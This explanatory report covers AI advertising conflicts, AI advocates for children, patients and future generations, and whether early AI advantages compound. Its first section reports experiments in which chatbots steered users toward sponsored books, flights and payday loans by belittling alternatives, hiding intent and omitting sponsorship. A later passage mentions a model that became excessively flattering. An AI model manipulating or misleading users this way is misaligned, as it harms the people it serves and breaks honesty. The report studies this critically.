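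In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people choosing at random would have picked one 20 per cent of the time.

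| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that shows sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

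Accuracy is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were actually promoted, and people who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22 per cent of people noticed any bias when the chatbot was openly persuasive, and 15 per cent when it hid its intent. The warning and labels reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but didn't realise the chatbot's arguments were part of the advertising.

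The chatbots promoted sponsored books largely by making the other books sound worse. They added caveats about the other books or described them briefly and flatly, while their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any form of praise. Readers can't easily spot this steering because a short, lukewarm description isn't false.

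The readers probably lost little. The sponsored books were no worse on average than the others, and people who had been steered were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But an advertiser's product may well be worse or more expensive than the alternatives. People may also be harder to steer when they are spending hundreds of dollars of their own money.

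Wu and colleagues tested 23 models on a case in which the sponsored product was clearly worse for the user. They told the models that the booking company preferred certain airlines, but framed this as a suggestion, not an order. The models then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. If the flights cost $300 and $550, a user who followed one such recommendation would overpay by $250, which is more than the $240 price of a year's subscription at $20 a month.

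When users asked to book a particular flight and a model brought up a sponsored alternative, it didn't mention the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average, though the models didn't make false claims about the flights. In another test, someone in financial trouble asked for advice, and the models had instructions to promote payday lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended a payday loan, while each of the other nine models recommended one in at least 60 per cent of cases.

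Most models recommended the more expensive flight less often when instructed to put the customer first. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90 per cent of the time. That looks like a failure to follow instructions rather than a bias towards the provider. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle such conflicts better.

Neither experiment tested ChatGPT's actual ads, which appear below the answer and, according to OpenAI, don't influence it. The closest comparison is the chatbot that put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. It steered people only slightly more than the search page did, and the difference could be chance. If OpenAI keeps its promise, its ads may affect people about as much as ordinary search ads. The danger is much greater if the model that gives the advice is also meant to sell products.

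### Can people pay to avoid the conflict?

A ChatGPT user can avoid ads by paying $20 a month, which is harder for people on low incomes. Free users can also opt out, but they then get fewer messages. An audit led by Emma Lurie used 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to be shown ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

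Paying doesn't remove every conflict of interest. ChatGPT Go subscribers still see ads. OpenAI also plans to make money from e-commerce, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, and several other companies are building ways to buy products inside their assistants. A provider that earns a fee on each sale has a reason to encourage purchases, whether or not the buyer subscribes. An employee whose firm pays for the assistant may see no ads, but the assistant can also take instructions from the firm.

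Advertising can also reach an agent that a user pays for, through the tools the agent uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool servers, which are programs that agents connect to for outside services. These servers can deliver ads to the agents themselves. The agent could then read ads that its provider didn't sell, without the user seeing them.

Still, a flat subscription probably gives a provider better incentives than advertising does. Heavy use raises the provider's computing expenses without raising its revenue, so the provider mainly needs customers to be satisfied enough to renew. A provider funded by ads can earn more from each additional reply, even if the user would have been better off closing the app.

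It is also unclear whether poorer people get worse advice from a conflicted assistant. In the flight experiment, models recommended the more expensive option to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. But an extra $250 is over 1 per cent of a $20,000 income, compared with just over 0.1 per cent of a $200,000 income. When users had already chosen another flight, two of the open-weight models also pushed the sponsored one more often on poorer people.

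### What advertising pays for

OpenAI defends ads in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) by arguing that they help keep a good assistant free for more than a billion people, many of whom would otherwise have a worse one or none. This is plausible for ordinary chat. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year comes to $2.50 each. A reply that takes 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs about 0.045 cents at the list price of GPT-6 Luna, so $2.50 a year would pay for about 15 such replies a day, though not for images, training or staff.

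Ad revenue would not pay for the AI agents that give people an advantage in a serious dispute. The $30 job with Astra described earlier would use up twelve years of one user's ad revenue. To fund agents this way, OpenAI would have to earn far more from each user by showing more ads or making them more persuasive.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a company that chooses its prices, the quality of its AI and the amount of advertising together. Ads make the service less useful, but a better service can make the ads more valuable. This gives the company a reason to improve its free plan, which benefits people who can't pay. But ads aren't the only way to fund a free assistant. ChatGPT was free for over three years before it had ads, and Claude still offers a free plan without them, although with tighter limits.

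### Making an assistant loyal

American lawyers already have rules for a service that someone else pays for. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a third party may pay a client's lawyer only if the client gives informed consent, the payer doesn't interfere with the lawyer's judgment, and the lawyer keeps the client's information confidential. OpenAI makes quite similar promises about independent answers and private conversations. But a client can complain to a disciplinary body or sue, while OpenAI's users mostly have to rely on the company's word. Consumer law gives them some protection. The FTC has acted against a website that presented paid rankings as objective, and could presumably act against an assistant that did the same.

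A fiduciary duty would require more than honesty about ads. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes that an assistant should disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or decline to help. If someone asked Grok about Elon Musk, for example, it could remind them that Musk's company owns it and that its answer may not be neutral. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that disclosure alone would be the weakest of these options.

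They instead suggest requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims. OpenAI says it already does this, but researchers are working on ways to combine the two. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes auctioning how strongly a model favours each brand as it writes, with a penalty for making the answer worse. There would be no separate ad to label. A rule on advertising would also not cover bias that nobody paid for. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* raises the possibility that a model's political answers might favour a party that has paid the company, or reflect the views of the company's owners.

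An audit could check whether the separation is real by asking an assistant the same questions with and without a sponsor. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the two:

P(product chosen | sponsorship) − P(product chosen | no sponsorship)

Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel chain in 20 per cent of answers without a sponsorship deal and in 24 per cent with one. This difference could easily be due to chance if each figure comes from 100 answers, but that is very unlikely if each comes from 2,000.

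Outsiders can't normally switch off a sponsorship deal to make this comparison. Even advertisers can't see the queries that OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, according to *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026). But an auditor could compare free accounts that have opted out of ads with free accounts that haven't, as long as both use the same model. This would miss any favouritism trained into the model, which would affect both groups, so a thorough audit would need access to the company's instructions and records.

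People could also leave a disloyal assistant. This is easier if they can take their chat history and preferences with them, since an assistant that has built up years of information about someone is hard to replace. Pattison and colleagues also expect users' own agents to make it easier to switch between online services. However, people who don't notice an assistant steering them have no reason to leave it, so portability would work better if auditors published their results.

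Running an open-weight model at home removes the provider, along with its ads and its use of the user's data, but it takes hardware and skill that many users of free assistants don't have. The model may also have absorbed biases in training, and it still depends on outside information. Qiu and Mei cite evidence that sellers can win market share among shopping agents by rewriting their product descriptions, and a model running at home would read the same descriptions.

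## Can AI represent people who cannot direct one?

AI can represent babies, unconscious patients and people not yet born, but so far it has mostly done so by estimating what an average person would want. The best evidence is from medical treatment, where models predict patients' wishes about as accurately as relatives do, and both are wrong roughly three times in ten. No published studies seem to have tested an AI advocate for children in court or for future generations.

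### What a representative needs

An AI can be intent-aligned only with a principal who wants something and can express it. A patient with advanced dementia once had wishes about treatment but can no longer state them. A newborn will have wishes in a few years. People who will be alive in 2080 but aren't born yet have no wishes, and today's decisions will affect what they come to want.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated several meanings of representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). One is authorisation, where people give someone the right to act for them. Another is accountability, where the representative has to answer to them afterwards, for example at an election. Neither covers what a good representative does in between. Pitkin argued that good representatives act in the interest of the people they represent and respond to what those people want.

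A lawyer with an adult client can meet all of these conditions, but a baby can't appoint, dismiss or contradict a lawyer. A court can do so on the baby's behalf, but it will judge the lawyer by its own idea of what is good for the baby. This may not be representation by Pitkin's standard, because she thought people had to be capable of judgment themselves to be represented rather than only taken care of.

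*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) reports that researchers usually test AI representatives as delegates, by how closely they match what people say they want. The paper also considers AI trustees, which would act in people's best interests even when those people disagree. Only a trustee can act for a newborn, who has never expressed any wishes. A patient who left letters about illness and death could have something closer to a delegate.

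### Relying on other people's AI

In the simplest design, there is no separate advocate, and each person's own AI gives some weight to everyone it affects. Claude's constitution takes this approach by asking Claude to be honest and considerate towards people it doesn't take instructions from, without representing them. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. It also asks Claude to weigh the benefits of a request against possible harm to third parties, society and non-human beings.

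Suppose a father in a custody dispute asks Claude to draft his proposal to the court. Claude should refuse to invent evidence against the mother, and it might point out that his plan would force the child to change schools. It can still write the strongest honest case for the plan. An advocate for the child would ask what the child wants, look for facts both parents left out, and perhaps argue for an arrangement that neither parent likes. Claude has no duty to do any of this, and the father would have good reason to distrust an agent that did so while working for him.

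The child can't easily get their own Claude either, since Anthropic requires users of its consumer app to be adults. People living in 2080 are in an even worse position. A mining permit and thousands of other decisions may each affect them a little, but no single conversation is likely to harm them enough for Claude to object. The constitution is also one company's policy, and Anthropic expects to revise it.

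### Advocates for children

The other design is to appoint a separate representative. Several kinds already exist, all of them human.

| Representative | Who appoints them | What they do | Who can correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal guardian | Usually a court or a parent's will | Makes everyday and major decisions for a child | A court, if someone brings a case |
| Guardian ad litem | A court, for one case | Investigates and recommends what is best for the child | The judge |
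| Health care surrogate | The patient in advance, or the law | Decides about treatment | Doctors, relatives or a court |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | The Welsh government | Advises and reviews public bodies | Ministers and the Welsh parliament |

American states that accept certain federal child-protection grants must appoint a guardian ad litem for the child in every abuse or neglect case that goes to court. Under the law, this person, often a volunteer, is supposed to learn about the child's situation first-hand. An AI could read a thousand pages of records overnight and notice that two reports contradict each other, but it would be much less likely to notice that the child goes quiet whenever an uncle enters the room. It therefore seems better suited to helping a guardian ad litem than to replacing one. Using an AI as a legal guardian would be riskier, because a judge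 reviews a guardian ad litem's recommendations before acting on them, while nobody reviews most of a legal guardian's decisions.

Children also gradually become able to give instructions. In English care cases, the child's solicitor normally takes instructions from the guardian, but must take them from the child if the child disagrees with the guardian and understands enough to instruct a lawyer. An AI advocate would need a similar rule, and someone other than the AI should decide when it applies.

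Hannah Jones, a British girl whose case made the news in 2008, refused a heart transplant. She later changed her mind, had the operation, and said at 18 that she was glad she did. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, use her case to ask whether doctors should consult an AI that predicts what a child will think in later life. They see the most promise for children who can't yet decide for themselves but one day will. The prediction could help doctors judge what is best for the child, or whether the child will keep resisting treatment. It couldn't stand in for the child's consent, although a prediction of an adult patient's earlier wishes might stand in for that patient's.

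They advise against such predictions for children who will never be able to decide for themselves. Data from other children would be a poor guide, since a severe disability or an early death changes what a person values, and nobody could ever check the predictions. Doctors should instead go by the child's best interests, including what the child seems to like and dislike now.

### Guessing what a patient would want

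When an adult can't decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate such as a close relative. In many countries, the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Most people leave no written instructions, and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*

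The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. It would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that respecting a patient means acting on that patient's own reasons, which a survey of other people can't reveal. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own writing.

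The table compares surrogates with early predictors. The figure for surrogates is from a 2006 review cited in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). The others are from *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) and from two studies of GPT-4, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* and the same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*

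| Who or what predicted | What they predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human surrogates | Patients' treatment wishes | About 68% |
| Machine learning models | Whether Swiss survey participants would want resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
| GPT-4, shown 28 earlier choices | Treatment choices of 50 synthetic cancer patients | 70.5% |
| GPT-4, shown 1 to 5 earlier choices | Kidney choices of 605 synthetic transplant patients | 75.5% to 80.0% |

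The Swiss study is the most convincing because it used real answers from 1,811 people and compared the models with the participants' partners. All three models did better than the partners, including one that used only demographic data. But the study tested only one yes-or-no question. The synthetic patients are weaker evidence because a statistical model generated their choices, and real people's choices may be less regular. GPT-4 also needed many examples in the cancer study, where it was right only 53 per cent of the time after seeing five choices.

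A language model may not be the right tool for learning a person's moral views. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether models could learn a person's views about which patient should receive a kidney. Language models hardly improved after seeing 20 of the person's decisions, while a small neural network trained on the same 20 predicted 82 per cent of the person's other decisions in one version of the test.

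Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient wrote about being kept alive by machines, the family doesn't need a personalised predictor, because they can read what the patient wrote, with more context than a model would preserve. If the patient wrote nothing relevant, the model can only make a plausible guess, at best based on what similar people want. The objection is strong when there is one clear letter, but weaker when the evidence is scattered over twenty years of emails. Even then, a program that found and quoted the relevant passages would be more useful to the family than one that announced a decision.

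It is better to use a predictor while the patient can still answer. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) discusses a suggestion that it could draft a person's advance instructions for the person to correct. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), participants who tried an agent for planning future care agreed with it 86.7 per cent of the time. The project is still at the proof-of-concept stage, according to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. Even good instructions can become outdated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about care unpredictably.

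### Why accuracy can mislead

If 70 out of 100 patients want resuscitation, a program that predicts "yes" for everybody is right 70 per cent of the time but wrong about every patient who would refuse. High accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a program can distinguish patients who want resuscitation from those who don't.

Attempts to simulate particular people have the same problem. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews to build AI agents that simulate about 1,000 people. The agents reproduced people's answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. A later project, Twin-2K-500, used more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans and scored 88 per cent on the same kind of measure, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

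The results were much weaker in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which gave people from that project 19 new studies and asked their AI twins the same questions. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale of 1 to 7, for example, predicting 6 when the person answers 5 scores 83 per cent.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
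|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

Twins given the 500 answers were slightly better at telling people apart than twins given only demographic facts, but hardly any more accurate. The twins were also more accurate for richer and better-educated people, so an advocate built this way could serve poor patients worse than rich ones.

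*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with an even simpler method, which predicts that everyone will give the average human answer to each question. The simpler method beat the models in all four datasets. Where people had answered the same questions twice, most of the differences between them were stable, so inconsistency alone does not explain the models' poor predictions. The language model captured about a tenth of what was stable and specific to a person's view on a particular question, while the person's own earlier answer captured 58 per cent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 in one of the datasets, and training models on human answers made them worse at predicting these person-specific views.

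These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be better. Ahn and colleagues also found that models predicted which policies people support much better than their answers to most other questions. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that many still stayed close to what is typical of people in general. An advocate with this weakness would fail the patients who need one most, those with unusual wishes, since ordinary hospital policy will often give other patients what they want.

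### Speaking for people who don't exist yet

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can review how public bodies account for the long term and make recommendations, but can't veto a decision. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a planned motorway near Newport. The government dropped the plan in 2019, citing its cost and environmental impact, so it is hard to tell how much difference she made. Such offices also depend on the present generation's goodwill. Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001 and didn't appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006.

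Future Design, a Japanese research programme, asks ordinary people to play the part of future generations. In a 2017 experiment by Yoshio Kamijo, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues, groups of three chose between two payments, and taking the larger one reduced what later groups could earn. The smaller payment was chosen by 28 per cent of groups, rising to 60 per cent when one member was assigned to speak for the later groups. Towns such as Yahaba have since had residents discuss local plans as if they lived in 2060. The experiment shows that a representative can change decisions without having a veto. But the later groups clearly stood to gain from more money, and it is much harder to say what residents of Yahaba will want in 2060.

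An AI could speak for absent people at any council meeting for almost nothing. The closest test is *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025), in which a tool listened to a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and generated comments on behalf of people who were affected but absent. Participants said the tool raised perspectives they hadn't considered, though some comments were too general. They also worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. The study didn't measure whether the comments changed the assembly's decisions.

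A panel of AI citizens from 2080 might also agree with one another too much. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found that groups of language models start a discussion with about a third as much diversity of opinion as human groups. Unlike the people such a panel would represent, competent adults whose agents deliberate for them, as on the experimental platform *Habermolt* (2026), can at least object if an agent misstates their views.

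Even a perfect prediction might not settle what to do, because a choice can shape the preferences by which people later judge it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe two ways this happens to children. A preference is self-reinforcing if people tend to be glad of whichever option they got, and self-negating if they tend to wish for the other. For example, if a city builds motorways, its residents in 2080 may love driving, and if it builds railways, they may love trains. An advocate could find that future residents would approve of either plan. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large policies also affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the two plans would eventually lead to different people being alive.

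An AI advocate can still defend things that nearly anyone in 2080 will need, such as clean water and a tolerable climate. It can also oppose decisions that are hard to reverse, so that later generations can follow their own tastes. Neither role determines how much people alive today should give up for those generations.

### Who can correct the advocate?

Unlike an adult who can give an AI agent new instructions, a patient in a coma can't correct what it says in their name, and may die because of its mistake. Earp and colleagues point out that even patients who recover may have changed too much to say what they would have wanted before. But they argue that this problem affects every way of deciding for such patients, so an AI predictor should be compared with a relative, who is also guessing. Researchers can make that comparison with people who can still answer, including some who are close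 to losing that ability. The argument is weaker for future people, because researchers can't test an AI advocate on anyone from 2080. A flawed model could also repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it, while a relative's mistake affects one patient.

Whoever appoints the advocate can also choose its values. A government that wants a dam could tell an AI advocate for future generations to give the most weight to cheap electricity. A hospital could prefer a predictor that tends to favor refusing expensive treatment. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported using predictors, but participants worried that hospitals might use them to deny costly care, and they wanted surrogates to keep the final say. Biased data could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Black and Hispanic patients in the United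 States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust, and a model could treat that pattern as a guide to what an individual wants.

Governments and courts choose human advocates too, but a person who receives improper instructions can resign and tell a newspaper, whereas an obedient AI may follow them. A body with no stake in the outcome should therefore appoint the AI advocate and publish its instructions. Cheap AI also allows several advocates where a court could afford only one person. A children's charity and a local authority could each instruct one, and a judge could hear both. The advocates would need to run on different models, or they might overlook the same things.

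Auditors could also check whether an advocate's advice depends on the person it represents. Ahn and colleagues reassigned each prediction to a different person in the same study, and the small link between predictions and individual answers almost disappeared. A hospital could run a similar test by giving its predictor another patient's letters. If the advice stays the same for patients who wanted opposite things, it reflects only what patients usually want.

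## Do early advantages in AI compound?

An early lead in AI compounds only if it makes its owner's resources grow faster than other people's, year after year. Wealthy people in several countries have earned persistently higher returns, so leads can grow, but that evidence mostly predates capable AI. The evidence on AI itself is mixed. AI has helped the least skilled workers most on fixed tasks, but in an experiment with Kenyan businesses, stronger businesses seem to have gained and weaker ones to have lost.

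### A head start or faster growth

Suppose a group owns 10 per cent of all resources and better AI doubles its resources once. Its share rises to 18 per cent and stays there if everyone's resources then grow at the same rate. If AI instead makes the group's resources grow 3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, its share reaches 18 per cent after 23 years and keeps rising.

If a group's wealth grows faster than everyone else's by a constant g per year, the ratio of its share to everyone else's grows by a factor of e^(gt) in t years. A group that starts with a share s owns half of all wealth after ln((1 − s)/s)/g years. If it starts with 10 per cent and its growth rate is 3 percentage points higher, this takes ln 9 / 0.03, or about 73 years.

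| Share at the start | Years to reach half with a gap of 1 point | With 3 points | With 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 153 | 46 |
| 10% | 220 | 73 | 22 |
| 25% | 110 | 37 | 11 |

The formula assumes that the gap never changes, that no tax reduces it and that other people never get the same technology. The last assumption is the least realistic for AI. If a gap of 10 points halves every five years as others catch up, a group that starts with a 10 per cent share in effect makes a one-off gain and levels off at just under 19 per cent.

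A bargaining advantage may also be too small to compound quickly. Suppose some landlords earn 5 per cent a year on their property and reinvest all of it. If better agents raise that income by 12 per cent, they earn 5.6 per cent. With a lead of 0.6 points over everyone else, they would need 366 years to go from a tenth of all resources to half.

Sociologists call the tendency of early advantages to compound the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Sharp and colleagues warn that AI agents could strengthen this effect, for instance by managing their owners' professional networks or improving the education of their owners' children. Four feedback loops could sustain a gap in growth: profits from AI can buy more computing power, using AI produces data and skill, AI can speed up research on better AI, and wealthy people can use their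 money to secure rules that protect their wealth.

### How long an AI company's lead lasts

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one company can serve a market more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive but each answer costs little, so a company with many users can spread the cost of training across them. Its users also generate data that could improve the next model and attract more users.

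Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that imitation is cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best language model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a considerably better model for just over $5 million, though that sum leaves out its earlier research. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They add that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power, so a rival with a much smaller budget can still offer a model nearly as good.

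History gives some support to the view that early advantages in AI don't compound. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it had more money and computers than any start-up. But OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it with money from outside investors.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that user data matters much now. Companies increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce input for this training is good practice problems. Too much training on what users like can make a model worse, as happened in 2025 when an OpenAI model became excessively flattering. User data could become important again if models have to learn practical trades by watching people work.

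The argument that early advantages don't compound is stronger for companies that make models than for companies that use them. A large landlord's AI agents could learn from ten thousand lease negotiations which offers tenants accept, while a tenant negotiates once every few years. Sharp and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which a dominant firm's private data improves its agents, better agents improve its service, and better service brings in more customers and data.

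At the price declines reported earlier, of 5 to 10 times a year, a rival that stays six months behind has costs two or three times the leader's, but this ratio doesn't grow by itself. It could grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose AI doubles the research speed of any laboratory whose models pass a certain level, and the leader reaches that level six months before its rival. In those six months the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, so its lead in capability doubles. The rival then speeds up too and the lead stops widening, unless the leader has meanwhile reached another level that doubles its speed again. OpenAI's researchers already use AI heavily, so this loop is more than hypothetical, but imitation and the rising cost of each further improvement work against it.

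Competition can also leave a company with little profit to reinvest. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045 in which four AI companies take in $10 trillion each but keep only 1 per cent as profit. Each would earn $100 billion, a smaller share of the world economy than Google earns today. They call this scenario plausible but not overwhelmingly likely. They also acknowledge that a chip maker or another supplier with market power might capture the gains instead. Competition between AI companies therefore doesn't guarantee that the money reaches ordinary people.

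### Who gains from using AI

In several studies of people doing set tasks, AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker performers. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced software that suggested replies. Workers resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average, with the largest gains among the less skilled and less experienced. The best workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The software was trained on past conversations, so it could pass on the best workers' habits to everyone else. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT also narrowed the gap between strong and weak writers among professionals given short writing tasks.

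Running a business is a less well-defined task. Nicholas Otis and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, whose businesses included farms, restaurants and internet cafés. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the other half got ordinary business-training guides. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no significant average effect on revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the assistant, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15 per cent.

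Stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked similar questions and got similar advice. They differed in which advice they followed, according to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works. Weaker entrepreneurs were more likely to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which cost them money without solving the underlying problem. Stronger ones chose suggestions that suited their business.

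The experiment lasted about two and a half months, too short to show whether the gap would compound. If two businesses would each have made $100 without the assistant, with it one makes $115 and the other $90. The gap grows only if the stronger business uses its extra $15 to earn more, for example by opening a second shop.

AI could narrow the gap between people on set tasks but widen it on open-ended ones. If one person writes letters worth 40 points and another writes letters worth 80, an assistant that writes letters worth 75 points would reduce the gap to 5. On an open-ended task, the two might instead choose projects for AI agents to carry out, where a good project earns $100 and a bad one loses $100. Someone who chooses well 80 per cent of the time would make $60 per project on average, while someone who chooses well 40 per cent of the time would lose $20. With a hundred agents, each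 working on one project, the better chooser would make $6,000 on average and the other would lose $2,000.

Sharp and colleagues also doubt that AI will keep narrowing the gap between less and more skilled workers, as it has in workplace studies, once firms move from tools to agents that run whole workflows. They cite studies of industries exposed to AI in which firms hired fewer junior staff while employment of senior staff held steady or grew. A firm may want fewer trainees even if a tool makes them almost as good as its experts, and a study of its workers' productivity doesn't include the people it never hires.

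Still, choosing goals may not remain a human advantage. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a newer one might ask more about a struggling café before suggesting lower prices. David Holtz, one of the researchers in Kenya, says there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice. But practice could add to early advantages, because people who can afford to run many agents also get the most experience directing them.

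### What the wealthy earn on their wealth

If wealthier people earn higher returns, a one-off gain from AI can make someone's wealth grow faster afterwards. In *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*, Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used tax records for all of Norway from 2004 to 2015. They found that people at the 90th percentile of wealth earned 18 percentage points a year more on their net worth than people at the 10th, or 10 points more after tax. Individuals' returns also persisted over time. In *Wealth Inequality in the US*, Xavier (2020) found that average yearly returns in the United States rise from 3.6 per cent at the 20th percentile of wealth to 8.3 per cent at the 99th.

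Neither gap can go directly into the growth formula, because growth also depends on how much people spend. In Norway, people whose debts exceed their assets also have negative returns on average, which probably accounts for much of the 18 points. Measured changes in wealth shares are a better guide. Fagereng and colleagues cite figures showing that the richest 0.1 per cent of Americans hold about 20 per cent of the wealth, after inequality at the top more than doubled in three decades. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent in 30 years implies a growth gap of 2.7 points a year.

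But the members of that top group change. *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?* compares the richest 0.1 per cent of Norwegian households with the median household aged 45 to 64. Higher saving rates explain 36 per cent of their extra wealth, inheritances 31 per cent, higher returns 28 per cent and labour income 5 per cent. About a quarter of these households started out, on average, owing more than they owned, and got rich through high pay as well as exceptional saving and returns.

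Some of the extra return is a reward for risk, but Fagereng and colleagues conclude that risk doesn't explain all of it, since returns differ persistently even on insured bank deposits. Even the part that rewards risk can widen gaps in influence, because a family that needs its savings for rent can't safely take the same risks.

Wealthier households don't always earn higher returns. Longmuir (2026) found no systematic link between financial wealth and returns in the Netherlands. Hayati, an economist at the University of Zurich, found that less wealthy households earned higher returns than wealthier ones before 1980, when inequality was falling.

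AI could narrow or widen the wealth gap between small savers and rich investors. A good AI adviser that costs almost nothing would help small savers most. But if better advice requires more computing power, rich investors can afford better advice. Spending $10,000 a year on investment research by AI would take 0.01 per cent of a $100 million fortune, but 10 per cent of $100,000 in savings.

### If capital no longer needs workers

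In the past, the returns on capital tended to fall as it accumulated. Each extra machine earned its owner less because there were fewer workers per machine, while workers became more valuable because they had more machines to use. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would end this pattern. Once robots could do all the work, a shortage of workers would no longer make extra robots less useful, and nearly all income would eventually go to the robots' owners.

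That would make income as unequal as ownership. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), could settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, inequality keeps growing.

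Private companies could widen the gap in returns between wealthy and ordinary savers. Their share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and ordinary savers can't buy into most of them. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist, 2026) also finds that the value created by innovation has shifted towards private firms, whose shares belong mostly to the wealthy. Automation would meanwhile stop people without wealth from getting rich through work. Poor countries would similarly lose their main way of catching up, which has been to make better use of their workers.

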